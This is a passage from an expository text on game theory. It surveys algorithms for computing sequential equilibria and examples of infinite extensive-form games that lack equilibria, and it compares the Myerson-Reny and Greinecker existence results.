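Elon Kohlberg and Philip Reny showed in 1997 that a finite list of such equations is always enough, and Graf and colleagues worked out how to construct it. They take logarithms, which turn products into sums and zero probabilities into infinite terms. They then look for the combinations in which the unknown mistakes cancel, with separate cases for whether each term is finite, positive infinity or negative infinity. This gives up to 3ᴹ cases, where M is the number of moves plus the number of pairs of points that share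 an information set.

The one-move entry game has five moves and one such pair, so there are 3⁶ = 729 cases. Only moves A and B affect player 2's belief, so dropping the other three leaves 3³ = 27 cases. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, each with two moves and one pair of points, so M is 36 even without counting the deal. That gives 3³⁶, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁷, cases before any simplification.

The program then passes the equations to an algebraic solver, which divides the solutions into pieces and gives a range for each unknown in terms of the earlier ones. The output for the belief-dependent entry game would look much like the table of equilibria we found by hand. The answers are exact and include infinite families of equilibria. Payoffs can also be left as letters, so in van Damme's variant of the entry game, for instance, the solver could work out how the equilibria change with x.

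The number of steps needed for solving can grow doubly exponentially with the number of unknowns. If it grew as 2 to the power 2ⁿ, three unknowns would take 256 steps, four would take 65,536, and five would take more than 4 billion. Graf and colleagues report that their program handles Selten's Horse and small signalling games, but they give no running times. They hope a better version could solve Kuhn poker. The method is therefore useful for checking a textbook example or a simple economic model, but not for a large, realistic game.

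### Following a path to one equilibrium

If only one equilibrium is needed, a numerical method can start from an easier game and gradually turn it into the original. Theodore Turocy did this with quantal-response equilibrium, in which players play every move with some probability, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. As players make fewer mistakes, their behaviour approaches a sequential equilibrium. Graf and colleagues call the existing implementation unreliable because of numerical instability, and Cao and Dang note that it can have trouble reaching the desired accuracy.

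Cao and Dang's characterisation replaces the search for a sequence of mistakes with a explicit procedure. They define an approximate equilibrium that has two small parameters, ε and γ, and requires only local optimality at each information set. They let ε go to zero with γ fixed, and then let γ go to zero. The limit is a sequential equilibrium, and every sequential equilibrium arises in this way. The definition still involves a limit, but the analyst now has a way to construct it, and can carry out both steps by hand for a small tree.

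For larger trees, they add an entropy term to each player's payoff, which rewards spreading probability over several moves. Each player then has a single best choice at every information set, and the program follows the solution as the entropy term shrinks. They wrote it in MATLAB and report that it ran efficiently in numerical experiments. Unlike the symbolic method, it finds one equilibrium at a time, so it doesn't show whether a more unusual one also exists.

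Cao and Dang's companion paper on Nash equilibrium applies a similar idea to subgame perfection. Local conditions need care there too. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 1, or continue and then choose between 2 and 0. If she plans to stop, but to take 0 if she does continue, she can't gain by changing either choice alone, but she can gain by changing both. Cao and Dang rule out such cases by adding a second set of strategies to the conditions, and beliefs that ignore a player's own earlier moves.

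### Games with no equilibrium

All these methods assume a finite number of moves, but economists usually let players choose a price, a quantity or a level of effort from a continuous range. The duopoly in the section on noise had such a choice and still had an equilibrium, but other games with continuous choices may have none.

Greinecker, Meier and Podczeck (2026), in *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games*, give a two-player game with a hidden action and no Nash equilibrium. Player 2 secretly picks 0 or 1. At the same time, player 1 picks a number between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from player 1's payoff. Player 1 then sees the product of the two numbers and guesses player 2's number. A wrong guess lowers player 1's payoff by a further 1 and gives player 2 a payoff of 1.

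Any positive payment reveals the number player 2 chose, so player 1 always wants to pay less, but not zero. If player 1 pays nothing, the number stays hidden, and player 2 can make player 1 guess wrong half the time by choosing at random. Player 1 therefore has no best payment. There is still an almost perfect solution, in which player 1 pays 0.01 and guesses correctly, because no other strategy can save player 1 more than 0.01.

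A game can also have no subgame-perfect equilibrium. Christopher Harris, Philip Reny and Arthur Robson published an example in 1995, which Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, set out with these rules:

- Player 1 picks a number a from −1 to 1 while player 2 picks L or R. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, and each then picks L or R without seeing the other's pick.
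- Players 3 and 4 each get a from R and −a from L.
- Player 2 wants to match player 3. L gives player 2 a payoff of 1 if they match and −1 if they don't, while R gives 2 or −2.
- Player 1 loses 10 if players 3 and 4 differ. Player 1 also gains |a| if players 2 and 3 differ, loses |a| if they match, and always loses a².

Let q be the probability that player 2 picks L. If q is above 1/2, player 1's best choice is a single positive number, so player 3 picks R. But player 2 would then also pick R, and q would be 0. If q is below 1/2, the same reasoning with the signs reversed makes q equal to 1.

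That leaves q = 1/2, where any nonzero a gives player 1 an expected payoff of −a², so player 1 wants a as close to zero as possible. At a = 0, players 3 and 4 are indifferent. If there is any chance that their replies differ, player 1 prefers a small enough nonzero a to zero, but a value even closer to zero is always better. If their replies never differ, neither can randomise their reply to either of player 2's moves. Player 2 then gets 1 or −1 from L and 2 or −2 from R. These payoffs are never equal, so player 2 has no reason to randomise.

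A public coin toss after the opening moves would solve this problem. Player 1 could pick zero, player 2 could randomise equally, and players 3 and 4 could both follow the coin. As *Dynamic games with (almost) perfect information* (2020) reports, Harris, Reny and Robson proved that public randomisation at each stage restores existence more generally.

In a signalling game, the sender's message can also take the place of the coin. Greinecker and colleagues adapt an example from van Damme's 1987 work and a 1996 paper by Alejandro Manelli. The sender's type t is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The sender picks a message a from −1 to 1, and the receiver sees a and replies with b, which is 1 or −1. The sender gets −|t − b + a| and the receiver gets a × b.

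The receiver's best reply has the same sign as the message. A sender of type 1 therefore wants to send a positive number as close to zero as possible, and a sender of type −1 wants to send a negative one. If both types send zero, the receiver is indifferent but can't tell them apart, so no reply suits both types and no equilibrium is sequentially rational.

The game still has Nash equilibria. For example, type 1 can send 0.1 and type −1 can send −0.1 if the receiver threatens to choose b by tossing a coin after any message closer to zero. This threat is empty, like Fight in the hidden entry game, because the receiver always does better by matching the sign of a nonzero message. Manelli restored the existence of a sequential equilibrium by letting the sender add a statement that does not directly affect payoffs, so that both types could send zero and say which reply they wanted.

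In both the four-player game and the signalling game, players can coordinate on tiny differences in what they see. As those differences shrink to zero, the coordination remains in the limiting outcome, but the players no longer have any information that could produce it. Myerson and Reny call this strategic entanglement.

### Why grids and small mistakes fail

Myerson and Reny (2020) show in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games* that trying to avoid the problem by limiting player 1 to a fine grid of actions can go badly wrong. In their example, chance picks θ = 1 with probability 1/4 and θ = 2 with probability 3/4. Player 1 picks x from 0 to 1 without seeing θ. Player 2 sees x if θ is 1 and x² if θ is 2, then guesses θ. Player 2 wants to guess correctly, while player 1 wants the guess to be 1.

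Suppose the grid is 0, 0.5 and 1. If player 1 picks 0.5, player 2 sees either 0.5 or 0.25 and knows θ exactly, so player 1 gets 1/4 on average. Without the grid, player 1 could pick about 0.71, whose square is 0.5, make player 2 guess 1 when θ is 2, and get at least 3/4. Player 1's equilibrium payoff is 1/4 on every finite grid with a point strictly between 0 and 1, however fine, but it is 0 in every Nash equilibrium of the continuous game.

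The usual definition of consistency also can't be applied, because it requires strategies that give every action positive probability, and no strategy can do this for every action in an interval. At most ten actions can have probability 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have probability 1/100 or more, and so on. The actions with positive probability can therefore be put in a list, but no list includes every number in an interval.

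Even if a strategy gives positive probability to every small interval of actions, the situations in which a reply matters may have probability zero. In another of Myerson and Reny's examples, chance draws a number from 0 to 1. Player 1 sees it and picks a number, then player 2 sees both and picks a number. Both players get 1 if all three numbers are equal and 0 otherwise. If both players pick at random, every interval has positive probability, but player 1 matches chance with probability zero. Player 2's failure to complete a match therefore doesn't affect expected payoffs, although subgame perfection requires all three numbers to match.

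Chance moves cause a further problem. Suppose player 1 can either pick a number or let chance draw one from a continuous distribution, and does best to leave it to chance. Player 2 sees the number but not how it was chosen. Chance draws any particular number with probability zero, so if we allow mistakes only by player 1, player 2 will attribute every number to a mistake by player 1, even though in equilibrium chance draws the number with probability 1.

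### Two repairs

Myerson and Reny respond to these problems by letting both the players and chance make small mistakes. They use a family of small changes to the game instead of giving every action positive probability at once. Far enough along in the family, any given action has positive probability, and so does almost any given result of a chance move. After every event with positive probability, each player's choice must give a payoff within ε of the best available.

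They then let ε go to zero and take the limit of the outcomes instead of the strategies. In the four-player game, this gives the natural answer, in which player 1 picks a number next to zero, and players 3 and 4 agree on L or R with equal probability. No strategies produce this outcome exactly, but some come as close as we like. In ordinary finite games, the limits are exactly the sequential equilibrium outcomes.

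However, mistakes by chance can justify some odd equilibria. Suppose chance draws two independent numbers, each uniform from −1 to 3. Player 1 sees only the first. Player 2's payoff depends only on the second, which nobody sees and which is positive on average. If player 2 infers from an unexpected move that the first number was exactly −1, Myerson and Reny's basic definition allows player 2 to conclude that the second was −1 too. This inference resembles the belief in the coin-toss game that continuing is evidence of tails. Myerson and Reny can exclude it by requiring chance's mistakes to be small and independent, and their existence theorem still holds.

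Greinecker and colleagues instead restrict the games by requiring the probability of each signal to vary continuously with earlier actions, so a slight change in an action can't reveal much more. This rules out the game in which player 1 learns a number by paying any positive amount but learns nothing about it by paying zero.

Continuity lets us treat signals as independent of the players' actions if we adjust the payoffs to compensate. In Huck and Müller's game with a 10 per cent error rate, we can pretend that s and c are always equally likely. If the leader plays S, we multiply the payoffs after s by 1.8 and those after c by 0.2. Against a follower who matches the signal, the leader's expected payoff is ½ × 1.8 × 4.8 + ½ × 0.2 × 1.6 = 4.48, the same as in the original game.

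Because nearby actions then have nearly the same consequences, it is enough to test with strategies that give every small interval of actions positive probability. A sequential equilibrium is a limit of strategies that pass this test with smaller and smaller errors. It always exists in these games, and the limit is a set of strategies rather than just an outcome. But the definition doesn't supply limiting beliefs, so an analyst can't judge an equilibrium by whether its beliefs are sensible.

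Greinecker and colleagues use their definition to revisit the leader's advantage under noise, in a duopoly where the follower's signal always falls within a narrow band around the leader's quantity. If the band is narrow enough, then in every sequential equilibrium the leader earns almost as much as with perfect observation. In our earlier duopoly, that means almost 2.25 instead of 2.

The result differs from Bagwell's because the follower can't dismiss every surprising signal as noise. A signal far from the expected quantity proves that the leader chose something else, so the follower has to respond to a quantity near the signal. When the band is narrow, at least one firm must randomise in equilibrium.

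The two existence theorems cover different kinds of hidden action:

| What player 2 learns about a choice from a continuous range | Myerson and Reny | Greinecker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Yes | No |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes |
| Whether player 1 entered, but not on what scale | Yes | Yes |
| The exact price, but not the quality | Yes | No |
| A smoothly noisy signal that can take any value after any choice | Yes | Yes |
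| A smoothly noisy signal within a band around the choice | No | Yes |

The entries assume continuous payoffs and bounded ranges of choice. The row on entry also assumes that entering is a separate decision. If staying out means choosing a scale of zero, a tiny scale reveals entry but zero doesn't, so information changes abruptly, as it does when player 1 pays to learn a number.

Myerson and Reny's theorem requires each signal to consist of exact components of earlier moves or chance results. The theorem allows noise as a chance move, but not impossible signals right next to possible ones, as at the edge of a band of possible signals. Greinecker and colleagues' approach doesn't allow a player to see a continuous choice exactly, because each possible choice would need its own signal with positive probability.

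Fabbri and Moroni show that if the set of actions is finite or countable, any amount of independent noise in what each player observes guarantees that a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium exists in a broad class of dynamic games. This holds even when there are infinitely many possible signals.
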